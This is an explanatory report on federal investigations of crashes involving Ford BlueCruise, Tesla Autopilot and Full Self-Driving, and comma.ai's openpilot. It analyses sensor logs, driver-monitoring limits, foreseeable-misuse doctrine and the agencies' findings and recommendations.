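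The sensors' response to the Honda is unknown because the module that should have saved their data recorded nothing. Data from other modules show that automatic emergency braking (AEB) was switched on but that the car never requested it.

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was traveling at 72.4 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in that lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver was getting out, when the Ford struck, killing both men.

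The road curved, limiting the view to about 524 feet, which a car covers in five seconds at 71 mph and nearly eight at 45 mph. Shortly before the crash, a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had swerved round the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford's 23-year-old driver told police that her car was in "auto drive". The NTSB used a hospital test to estimate her blood alcohol at the time of the crash as 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. Another test found cannabis.

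### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

The module in the Philadelphia car worked, saving readings five times a second starting two seconds before impact. In the table below, the distances to the Elantra are calculated from the car's speed, and the last column shows what the fused camera and radar data contained.

| Time before impact | Speed | Distance to the Elantra | Fused camera and radar data |
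|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 71.1 mph | 209 ft | A moving vehicle 233 ft ahead, 15 ft to the right |
| 1.8 s | 71.0 mph | 188 ft | The same vehicle, 16 ft to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 70.7 to 71.5 mph | 167 to 63 ft | No vehicle |
| 0.4 s | 71.7 mph | 42 ft | A stationary vehicle 49 ft ahead, 1.5 ft to the left |
| 0.2 s | 72.0 mph | 21 ft | A stationary vehicle 26 ft ahead |
| 0 s | 72.3 mph | 0 ft | A stationary vehicle at the point of impact |

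The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, already in the next lane and just beyond the Elantra. The record starts too late for the NTSB to tell when the Genesis had changed lanes, or whether this was a cut-out.

The module then listed no vehicle for about a second, although the Elantra was straight ahead. The sensors may still have detected the Elantra, and the software may have been tracking it without selecting it as the lead vehicle in the car's lane. The car tracks several objects at once, but the module saves only the selected one.

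The stopped car first appeared in the recorded data 0.4 seconds before impact. The fused confidence was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking requires a 5. It was still 0 at impact, so the software never requested emergency braking. Forward collision warning has no such threshold, and the software requested a warning within the last 0.2 seconds. The module does not record whether the warning reached the driver, who could not have reacted in time anyway.

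A separate variable records whether the forward camera system has detected a threat. It stayed at "not detected" throughout, and the car logged no blockage of the camera. The NTSB therefore thinks the late detection most likely came from the radar, and that a radar signal alone may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking.

One second before impact, the camera saved a 120-by-160-pixel image in which investigators could make out a car about 100 feet ahead in the left lane and what looked like a person beside it. This image is probably the best evidence in the case about which part failed. Investigators could see the car even at that low resolution, so darkness alone doesn't explain the failure, which came after the camera captured the scene. The vision software may have missed the Elantra, or it may have recognised a car but wrongly placed it outside the Ford's path, which is easier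 to do on a curve.

Even a threshold of 1 would have left the brakes off, because the confidence was 0. Had it been 3 or 4, one could blame a cautious rule for overriding a fairly good estimate. The zero is hard to interpret, though, because the software also gave a 0 to the Genesis while tracking it. The number seems to express confidence that an object is a threat, not just that it exists.

By the time the Elantra appeared in the record, braking could have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph. The car needed about 190 feet to stop from 71 mph, so AEB would have had to start braking 1.8 seconds before impact, when the fused data still contained the Genesis. Later braking could still have made the crash much less violent. The car would have hit the Elantra at less than 30 mph if braking had started 1.6 seconds before impact, and at about 50 mph if it had started when the camera saved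 that picture.

The speeds in the table show that the car slowed very slightly to 70.7 mph and then gained 1.6 mph in the last 1.2 seconds, although the driver was not pressing the accelerator. The change is small, and the NTSB describes the speed as steady, but the timing would fit a cruise control that had lost its lead vehicle and was returning to its set speed. The Tesla in Culver City did the same, with much stronger acceleration.

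### Why the cruise control did not slow down

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) can begin slowing a car much earlier than AEB, which is a last resort, but both cars were going too fast for ACC to respond to a vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. The NTSB puts Ford's cut-off for this response at 65 mph, and NHTSA puts it at 62. Since 62 mph is about 100 km/h, one agency may be quoting a metric setting and the other a rounded or slightly different one, but that is a guess.

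Ford told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which a car slows suddenly in fast traffic for a sign or an overpass. The risk grows with speed because the system has to determine which objects are in the car's path from farther away. At 75 mph, stopping at a moderate 0.3 g takes about 630 feet. At that distance a 12-foot lane is only about 1.1 degrees wide, so a small error in angle can make a roadside object appear to be in the car's path.

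Ford's concern is reasonable. Drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise, according to Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. If a car passed one bridge or large sign per mile and mistook one in 100,000 of them for a stopped vehicle, there would be 10,000 false alarms over those miles. Some might lead to rear-end crashes.

Ford let drivers use BlueCruise hands-free at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, the cruise control was programmed to ignore any car that had stopped before coming into range. Automatic emergency braking was still available, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to have enough detection confidence to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. At night on a fast highway, Ford was relying almost entirely on the driver to respond to a stopped car.

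Ford could have addressed this by limiting hands-free driving to speeds at which ACC still responded to stopped vehicles, or by having the car sound a warning when it detected a doubtful object. Neither change would have required the cruise control to brake for every such object, but the first would have made the system less convenient and the second would have caused false warnings.

### What the owner's manual said

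Ford's manual does not mention the 65 mph rule. For ACC, it warns that "the system is not a crash warning or avoidance system", and it tells BlueCruise users that they are responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times. It says that AEB and FCW work from 3 mph up to the car's top speed, for both stationary and moving vehicles. It also says that both may perform worse at night and have trouble with vehicles without tail lights, but it gives no specific warning about stationary vehicles.

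A careful reader of Ford's information for owners could have concluded that the car would brake for a stopped vehicle at any speed, though less reliably in the dark. The NTSB calls the information "somewhat conflicting" and says it is unclear whether anyone should have expected the two functions to work in these crashes. Tesla, Volvo and Ram told owners more plainly than Ford did that their cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle.

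A better manual might not have helped, since the Tesla driver in Culver City had never opened his. The NTSB goes further and states that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either Ford crash. That finding is hard to accept in full, because the NTSB also says it could not determine how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise, and neither driver could have learned about the 65 mph rule from the manual.

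### How short glances reset the timer

Every Mach-E with BlueCruise has a camera on the steering column that tracks the driver's head and eyes. Safety experts had wanted Tesla to adopt this kind of driver monitoring system (DMS) in place of its steering-wheel sensor. In San Antonio, the camera tracked the driver's gaze reasonably well, but Ford's rule for interpreting the measurements let him look away for most of the last five seconds before the crash.

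The driver, a 44-year-old man on his way home to Houston, was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The driver-monitoring system alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. At the second alert he was almost 880 feet from the Honda, more than twice the distance he needed to stop. He presumably looked up, but by five seconds before impact his eyes were on the screen.

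| Time before impact | Where the driver was looking | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Screen, for 1.4 s | 548 ft |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road, for 0.4 s | 394 ft |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Screen, for 1.6 s | 351 ft |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road, for 0.4 s | 175 ft |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Screen, for 1.0 s | 131 ft |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road, for 0.2 s | 22 ft |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five. (Elsewhere the NTSB gives the total as at most 0.4 seconds, but only one second fits the full sequence.) A glance at the road of 0.2 seconds, which is one reading in the log, is normally enough to restart the monitor's five-second count towards an alert. The system rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no further alert.

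The glance at 394 feet was about the driver's last chance to stop. From 74.7 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop in about 351 feet, while one who takes two seconds needs about 406. But the glance lasted 0.4 seconds, which is very little time to realise that a car is standing still. According to the NTSB, the main cue was looming, the growth of the Honda's image as the Ford approached. The image would have grown by about an eighth during the glance. If the Honda had been moving at 65 mph, the growth would have been 1 to 2%, so a driver could in principle have seen the difference, but only if he was looking for it.

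Drivers on a quiet highway generally don't expect a hazard. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, viewers could usually spot it in less than half a second. When only 1% did, they missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. The driver in one of the crashes told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

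Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, sets a stricter test for driver monitoring. It expects an alert after the driver looks away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The driver's glances at the road in San Antonio would not have reset it. It is less clear whether this rule would have produced another alert in time. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but this total includes part of the long glance away that triggered the first alert, most of which came before the 30 seconds began. The log also has gaps, during which he may have looked at the road for two seconds.

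A still image from two seconds before impact also raises the possibility that the driver was drowsy. His head was at or near the headrest, his left eye looked closed and his right eye was half open. A man in glasses could easily look like this on camera when he glances down at a screen, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. But the monitor was not designed to detect drowsiness. Ford has a separate function for that, which checks for irregular steering and therefore works only when the driver is steering.

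### A phone in the line of sight

In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver looking through the windshield for all of the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. The still image, again from two seconds before impact, shows her upright with both eyes open. Her left hand, at the edge of the frame, holds a dark object with a straight lower edge and curved corners.

Investigators suspected that the driver had been holding a phone. In November 2024, they used a stationary Mach-E at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, to find out what the monitor would register in that case. They adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the crash image. A volunteer then took the driver's position, with his forearms against the wheel and a six-inch phone above it, so that only the phone's lower edge was in the picture. He looked in turn at the phone and at markers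 on and just below the windshield. Each time his eyes settled, he said "done" and investigators noted the zone the monitor assigned. They did this with the phone upright, with it on its side and with no phone.

When the volunteer looked at the phone, the monitor classified him as looking through the windshield, whichever way he held the phone. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone, it correctly registered his gaze as on the instruments. It also classified his gaze correctly when he looked at the markers, except in one case when it switched back and forth between the two zones. The software therefore measured the direction of his gaze fairly accurately. But the camera points at the driver's face and cannot detect an object between the wheel and the windshield, so the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something in front of it.

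The test involved one volunteer, three inches taller than the driver, in a parked car. It shows that the driver could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but not that she did. Investigators never got data from her phone, and her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash. She might also have been staring at the road and failed to react because she had so much alcohol in her blood. The NTSB therefore concluded only that the monitor's limits "would have permitted" her to use a phone in a distracting way.

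Ford could fix the San Antonio problem by changing the reset rule, using measurements the car already makes. The Philadelphia problem is harder to fix because the system lacked the information it needed. Ford would have to give the camera a wider view, train software to recognise a hand holding a phone, or find some other sign that the driver is not paying attention to the road.

### Safety functions that BlueCruise did not require

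The NTSB also criticised the way Ford had combined BlueCruise with the car's other functions. It named four faults:

- Drivers could switch AEB off and go on using BlueCruise.
- BlueCruise did not require Intelligent ACC, a form of cruise control that adjusts to the speed limit.
- Drivers could set Intelligent ACC to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph.
- Hands-free driving remained available in work zones with reduced limits.

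AEB was on in both cars, so the first fault played no part. The others may have played a part in the Philadelphia crash. Intelligent ACC gets the speed limit from a stored map and from road signs read by the camera, which takes priority if the two disagree. The Ford's map still had the normal limit of 55 mph, while roadside signs showed 45. With the maximum tolerance, the camera's reading would have allowed 65 mph. The car was traveling at 71 to 72 mph, so the NTSB concluded that Intelligent ACC was off.

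This is plausible but not certain, because no module recorded the function's status or the limit it had detected. The inference depends on whether the camera read the signs. If the camera missed them, the map would have allowed 75 mph, and Intelligent ACC could have been on throughout. In San Antonio, the Ford was only about 5 mph over the limit, which the function would have permitted anyway.

Even if Ford had made Intelligent ACC compulsory, the Philadelphia driver could have approached the Elantra at 65 mph. Automatic braking would then have needed about 160 feet instead of 190. The disagreement between the two agencies matters only at this speed, where the cruise control could still have responded to a stationary vehicle by the NTSB's figure but not by NHTSA's. At the posted 45 mph, the cruise control could have responded and automatic braking would have needed only 81 feet. The NTSB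 concluded from lower-speed tests of the car that its warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help at the posted speed.

Ford had nonetheless restricted hands-free driving to mapped highways and monitored drivers' eyes as well as their hands, as the NTSB had urged other carmakers to do after the Williston crash. The two crashes show that a driver can be badly distracted on an approved road without a camera-based monitor detecting it. It isn't possible to tell from these crashes whether Ford's measures made BlueCruise safer overall, because nobody can count the crashes they prevented.

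### Probable causes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, likely by the navigation display, and relied too much on BlueCruise. The contributing factors it listed were that the partial automation, including AEB, could not detect and respond to the Honda, and that the Honda was positioned in the lane, possibly because its driver was impaired.

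The report attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment by alcohol, which cannabis may have worsened. It also attributed the crash to her distraction, likely by a phone, and her overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. Her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise contributed to the crash.

The NTSB therefore lists the failure to detect the stopped car as a contributing factor in San Antonio, where the sensor data is missing, but not in Philadelphia, where the data survives. It does not explain the difference, though it may have thought that excessive speed and alcohol accounted for most of what went wrong in Philadelphia. The San Antonio finding is still a change from Culver City, where the NTSB left the late detection out of its statement of probable cause.

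### Recommendations and replies

The NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations in letters dated 14 April and asked for replies within 90 days.

| Recipient | New recommendations |
|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for partial automation that cover which safety functions must run together, driver engagement, misuse, and maximum speeds suited to the system's abilities |
| NHTSA | Require cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes and to record data on partial automation; require monitoring that counts repeated short glances and can tell the road from an object in front of it |
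| Ford | In new vehicles, improve driver monitoring in the same ways, require AEB during BlueCruise, and set speed tolerances that suit the system and the road |

It also repeated an earlier call for NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that can stop or limit alcohol-impaired driving. Such technology might have helped more in Philadelphia than any change to BlueCruise.

The NTSB did not directly recommend that Ford drop its rule on stationary vehicles or improve its vision software. It judged that both crashes were probably beyond what the cars' warning and braking systems could handle, and noted that a new federal braking standard covers such situations. It did not test that judgment on a Mach-E at night and at highway speed. Its recommendations to Ford also do not cover cars already on the road.

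Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise," according to Noble in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*. The claim about defects is compatible with the NTSB's findings, which mostly concern how Ford designed the system, not parts that broke. Ford also called alcohol a key factor in both crashes. That is true of the driver in Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the man with alcohol in his blood was in the stopped car, and police found no sign that the Ford driver had been drinking.

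Noble also reports Ford's position that how AEB and Intelligent ACC functioned was not a factor in either crash. This is difficult to reconcile with the probable causes, which include AEB's failure to respond in San Antonio and the integration of speed control in Philadelphia. Ford may mean only that neither function malfunctioned. Ford has already addressed one of the criticisms by making BlueCruise 1.4 and later versions work only with AEB switched on. That change would not have altered the outcome in either case, and the trade publication CBT News reports that the board thought the crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise.

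NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and had three BlueCruise investigations pending, according to the journalist Shepardson. At the hearing, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that hands-free systems are convenient but don't improve safety, because drivers rely on them too much (Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*). These two crashes illustrate the overreliance she described, but whether hands-free systems improve safety overall depends on crash rates.

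Ford has since announced a second generation of BlueCruise, which its subsidiary Latitude AI developed. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that the new system will drive from on-ramp to off-ramp, including merges and interchanges, while the driver supervises. It will first appear in an electric pickup priced at about $30,000. Both recommendations to Ford concern new vehicles, so the pickup will show early on how far the company has followed them.

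## Defect investigations that compare many crashes

The two fatal Ford crashes are also part of a NHTSA defect investigation, which groups them with other crashes and with complaints from drivers who braked in time. The agency has to decide whether something is wrong with every car of a given design, so it looks for problems that recur across incidents. When dozens of drivers have hit things that were in view for five seconds or more, driver distraction is a much weaker explanation than it would be for a single crash.

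A pool of crashes, like a single crash, leaves out everything that ended well. Suppose a car fails to slow for a stopped vehicle 100 times, and the driver brakes in 99 of them. Investigators see only the case in which the driver did nothing. A pool of such cases will show drivers failing every time, although they nearly always succeed. NHTSA is also more likely to learn of some crashes than others. A collision with a police car almost always produces a police report and often a news story, while a low-speed bump into a broken-down van may produce neither.

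### Sixteen crashes at emergency and roadwork scenes

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation of Autopilot, PE21-020, on 13 August 2021, after eleven Teslas using the system had hit vehicles at emergency scenes, starting with the Culver City crash. Investigators dropped one crash, in which the struck vehicle was outside the traffic lanes with no lights on, and added six others. On 8 June 2022 they upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which covered about 830,000 cars. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports the findings from the resulting 16 crashes, all on controlled-access highways.

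| Finding | Crashes with the necessary data |
|---|---|
| The driver could have seen the scene for 8 seconds on average | Those with video |
| Forward collision warning (FCW) sounded in most, just before impact | 16 |
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) intervened in about half | 16 |
| Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, on average | 16 |
| No driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact | 11 |
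| The car registered the driver's hands on the wheel | 11 |
| Nine drivers got no attention alert until the last minute, and four of those got none at all | 11 |

At 70 mph, a car covers about 820 feet in eight seconds. That is more than twice the distance a driver who takes two seconds to react needs to stop.

The warnings and braking suggest that many of these cars eventually detected the vehicle ahead. In about half the crashes, the software's confidence was high enough to trigger braking, which it never was in Culver City or in the two fatal Ford crashes. When the cars braked, at least part of the problem was that they responded too late.

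Autopilot's late shutdown left drivers almost no time to respond to it. It also means that NHTSA would miss many of these crashes if it counted only those in which the system was on at the moment of impact. In a later letter to Ford, the agency asked for every crash in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

Most of the drivers seem to have been meeting the monitor's requirements. NHTSA's figures are slightly inconsistent, since it also says that only two drivers received an alert in the last five minutes before the crash, but either way the monitor seems to have rarely issued alerts. The Culver City crash, the best documented of the group, was unusual because the car detected no hands on the wheel for almost four minutes. It therefore can't have been one of the eleven cases with detailed data.

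NHTSA also examined 191 crashes of other kinds. It excluded 85 because another vehicle or other outside factor was involved, or because there was too little evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was a driver who did not respond adequately. In about a quarter, the main factor was the use of Autopilot in conditions that Tesla's manual warned about, such as rain, ice or ordinary roads with cross traffic. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106, and in 37 of those the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash.

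### From 956 crashes to 467

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that the quality of the evidence varied. For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, investigators could use onboard video, crash recorders and logs. For the 510 from the following year, they relied mostly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. They sorted the crashes as follows.

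| Group | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept:** the front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| **Kept:** the car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| **Kept:** the driver seems to have switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| **Set aside:** another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| **Set aside:** too little evidence | 131 | 4 |
| **Set aside:** unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
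| **Set aside:** the car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| **Set aside:** other | 37 | 0 |

The groups NHTSA kept total 467 crashes. It excluded 296 others because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little evidence. This sorting required judgment, and NHTSA does not say, for example, how it classified a crash with a car that had stopped illegally in a live lane. Its conclusions are also of little use for judging Full Self-Driving, because it set aside the 75 crashes involving that system.

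The frontal group accounts for all the deaths in the 467 crashes. It includes the emergency-scene crashes that started the investigation, but also very different ones. In March 2023, a Model Y in North Carolina seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. In July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path in a fatal crash. NHTSA does not break down the 211 frontal crashes by what the cars hit, so the number that involved stopped vehicles is unknown.

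For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It was ten seconds or more in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight. To stop from 70 mph, a driver who takes two seconds to react needs the distance the car would cover in about 3.6 seconds at that speed. An attentive driver could therefore have stopped in the 59 crashes where the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. In the 42 with two to five seconds, whether the driver could have avoided the crash depends on the speed and whether there was room to steer around the hazard. NHTSA's closing summary describes the whole frontal group as crashes that an attentive driver had time to "avoid or mitigate", though in some of them the driver could probably only have made the crash less severe.

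Data on the driver's reaction existed for 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the same was true of steering. Selection distorts these percentages most, because drivers who brake earlier usually don't crash. NHTSA's analysis also has no comparison group to show how often drivers who hit stopped vehicles without any assistance brake too late.

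The same caution applies to driver monitoring. When an alert makes a driver look up in time, there is no crash to record, so the pool contains the monitor's failures and few of its successes. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often the monitor worked, although it proves that a driver could satisfy the monitor while missing an obvious hazard, and that this happened many times.

The two groups without deaths had little to do with stopped vehicles, but one of them shows how confusing the controls could be. In that group, drivers turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

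### Weak controls and high authority

NHTSA based its main conclusion partly on crashes and partly on a comparison of Tesla's cars with others. For the comparison, it sent questions to twelve other manufacturers, and its staff tried out several systems. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on driver engagement with a system that people could use with few restrictions.

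When a driver adjusted the wheel by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its automated steering. The other systems that NHTSA tested allowed the adjustment, pausing lane centering and then resuming it. Autopilot drivers could easily learn to leave the wheel alone, except for the touch needed to avoid the monitor's warnings. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which it thought led people to expect a car that did not need a driver. Rivals used words such as "assist" and "team" in their product names.

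NHTSA's closing summary of the case, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), describes a mismatch between "weak usage controls and high control authority". Control authority is, roughly, how much of the driving the system takes over. The mismatch led drivers to expect more of Autopilot than it could do, and NHTSA concluded that this produced foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

NHTSA did not base this finding on a crash rate because it didn't trust the counts. Tesla learns of most crashes through a mobile data link, and mostly only when an airbag, seat-belt tensioner or similar device has fired. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. Even a severe crash can go unreported if it breaks the antenna. Most other carmakers wait for customers to file claims and may well hear of even fewer crashes. NHTSA thought Tesla's data link explained only part of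 the difference in reports between Tesla and its rivals, but could not say how much. The data link probably also skews the mix of crashes Tesla learns about, since a high-speed frontal impact is much more likely to fire an airbag than a scrape along a barrier.

NHTSA began by asking why Teslas hit emergency vehicles, and in October 2021 it asked Tesla about software updates meant to detect emergency lights in the dark. By the end of the three-year investigation, its stated problem was that Autopilot's controls might not keep drivers engaged. NHTSA assumed that Autopilot would sometimes meet obstacles it couldn't handle, and asked whether the design kept drivers ready to respond. The defect was thus in human supervision and in the rules Tesla's engineers had written to maintain it. NHTSA made no finding on whether the vision network was worse than it should have been.

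Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. NHTSA closed EA22-002 on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query on the remedy.

### When misuse counts as a defect

Fortune (2024) reports that Tesla has repeatedly said its cars can't drive themselves and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. If every driver in the crashes being compared ignored that instruction, it is reasonable to ask why the car is considered defective.

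When NHTSA upgraded the case in 2022, it wrote that a driver's misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the system's design or operation makes the misuse foreseeable. Partial automation depends on a person to supervise it, so NHTSA considers whether the design helps or hinders that person when it assesses the car's safety.

The principle is much older than driver assistance. In 1975, a federal appeals court held that a defect can include failures caused by owner abuse if the abuse is reasonably foreseeable. The case concerned broken wheels on General Motors pickups, some of which owners had overloaded.

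Pooling crashes helps most in judging whether misuse is foreseeable. That depends on how drivers generally behave, and a single crash is poor evidence of this. In the Autopilot case, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role.

It is hard to say where a carmaker's responsibility for foreseeable misuse ends, because people also speed, drink and send messages in cars with no automation at all. NHTSA narrows the doctrine considerably by tying it to the system's design. On this view, Tesla is responsible for a design that made drivers feel safe looking at their phones and that failed to detect when they did. The comparison with rivals supports this view because it shows that stricter designs were feasible. But the view still doesn't give a clear rule for a case like Philadelphia, where the driver was drunk and far over the speed limit.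 NHTSA has not had to defend its reading in court against Tesla, because Tesla filed a recall.

### Ford: drivers who braked in time

The Ford case, EA25001, includes evidence that the Autopilot pool mostly lacks. For the first stage, Ford supplied data on about 2.5 million Ford and Lincoln vehicles with some form of partial automation. For these vehicles, NHTSA found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash.

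Only six of the 32 crashes clearly fit the pattern. Two were the fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In the other four, a Ford also hit a stopped or slow vehicle, or another stationary object, in its lane. Two of those four cars were Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and the other two were different models with Ford's hands-on system, which uses the same kind of cruise control. The two hands-on crashes are a small sample, but they suggest that the pattern doesn't depend on hands-free driving.

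The reports without a crash partly make up for the selection problem. Drivers often reported that cruise control unexpectedly failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, and that they had to brake hard or the car's emergency braking activated. At least some of these drivers were watching the road well enough to stop. Their reports are therefore evidence that the cruise control's limits cause problems even when drivers supervise it effectively, which is hard to learn from crashes alone.

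NHTSA does not say how many of the 2,004 reports described this problem. Drivers who knew that the car might ignore a stopped vehicle had less reason to complain, and complaints normally lack the sensor data needed to find out which part failed.

NHTSA concluded that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night "appear to be factors" in the collisions and in several near misses. One of those limits is the speed cut-off that Ford wrote into its cruise control. NHTSA's conclusion is compatible with the NTSB's finding of overreliance, since a collision happens only if the car doesn't slow and the driver trusts it to.

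In June 2025, the agency sent Ford a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) defines the alleged defect as the system's failure to avoid or mitigate a crash with something in front of it. That is a broader definition than in the Autopilot case, where the stated problem was the driver's lack of engagement. The letter asks for:

- the miles driven with BlueCruise on, which NHTSA would need for a crash rate
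- the engineering reasons for every limit on braking that depends on speed or on the type of hazard, with the alternatives that Ford considered
- Ford's evidence on whether customers understand what the system can and can't do
- every form of misuse that Ford considered during development, and what it did about each

NHTSA applies the legal doctrine through its question about misuse. If Ford listed phone use, it foresaw the problem and has to explain its safeguard; otherwise, NHTSA can ask why Ford left phone use out.

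The investigation was still open in March 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature*. NHTSA's 18-month target for this stage expired in July.

### Full Self-Driving: cameras that could not see

Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021. A car that relies on cameras alone must detect when glare, dust or fog has degraded their view, so Tesla wrote software to do this and warn the driver. NHTSA opened a case on crashes in poor visibility in October 2024. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars with Full Self-Driving.

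NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software either failed to detect that the cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's responses included further crashes, in which the car also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In these crashes, the car's sensing failed, and the car then did not detect the failure. The second failure is arguably worse for the driver, who can take over when the car's view is obscured, but only with enough warning. Radar copes much better with glare and dust, and might have helped these cars follow a moving vehicle. It would have helped less with a stopped one, for the same reasons that engineers came to distrust radar echoes from stationary objects.

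Tesla began to develop an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. The update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's analysis. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so the agency suspects that there were more. The agency is looking at six further incidents and, on its usual timetable, would finish in September 2027.

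### openpilot: whose software was it?

The newest case concerns a $999 device from comma.ai that car owners install themselves. It mounts on the windshield, uses cameras to monitor the road and controls the car through its existing electronics. The device runs openpilot, driver-assistance software that comma.ai develops and publishes for anyone to modify.

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26007 on 21 September 2026, covering about 30,000 comma.ai devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that cars with the device hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane in five crashes, which killed three people and injured 11. The agency's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". NHTSA also quotes comma.ai's advertising, which promises "hands free driving for the car you already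 have". Like the name Autopilot, this advertising bears on whether the company could foresee that drivers would rely on the system too much.

One of the two fatal crashes happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit a marked police car that stood empty in the left lane with its lights flashing, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026).

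It is unusually hard to tell which part failed, or even whose part it was. The device had power or was engaged in several of the crashes, but *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (汽车商业评论, 2026) points out that a device can be on without driving the car. On some cars openpilot controls both steering and speed, while on others it only steers, and the factory cruise control follows traffic and brakes. A crash in one of the latter cars could result from the carmaker's radar rules rather than comma.ai's vision software. Rivian owners, for instance, have reported that openpilot used their cars' own radar to keep its distance, though Castillo (2026), in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, could not confirm that current versions still do.

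comma.ai warns that a vehicle standing still in the lane may impair the performance of openpilot's cruise control. It also limits by design how hard openpilot can brake. On a car where openpilot controls the speed, it might therefore recognise a stopped police car correctly and still be unable to stop in time. Steering offers no reliable way out either, since comma.ai's *Limitations* page says that the software may not steer to avoid stopped vehicles.

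The modified software raises a new question about foreseeable misuse. Because comma.ai publishes its code for people to change, it could certainly foresee that they would. It is much less clear whether that makes the company responsible for a change it neither wrote nor tested. NHTSA aims to finish the preliminary evaluation in May 2027.

### The same crash from different causes

The four cases involve similar crashes, but the evidence points to different parts of the system.

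| Case | Design | Failures the evidence suggests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot (EA22-002) | Radar and camera; later cars camera only | Human supervision; late detection in some crashes | Closed in April 2024 after a recall |
| Ford (EA25001) | Radar and camera | A hand-written rule, detection at night, human supervision | Open as of March 2026 |
| Full Self-Driving (EA26002) | Camera only; largely one trained model since 2024 | Sensing, and the warning that sensing had failed | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
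| openpilot (PE26007) | Camera; factory cruise control on some cars | Not yet known | Preliminary evaluation since September 2026 |

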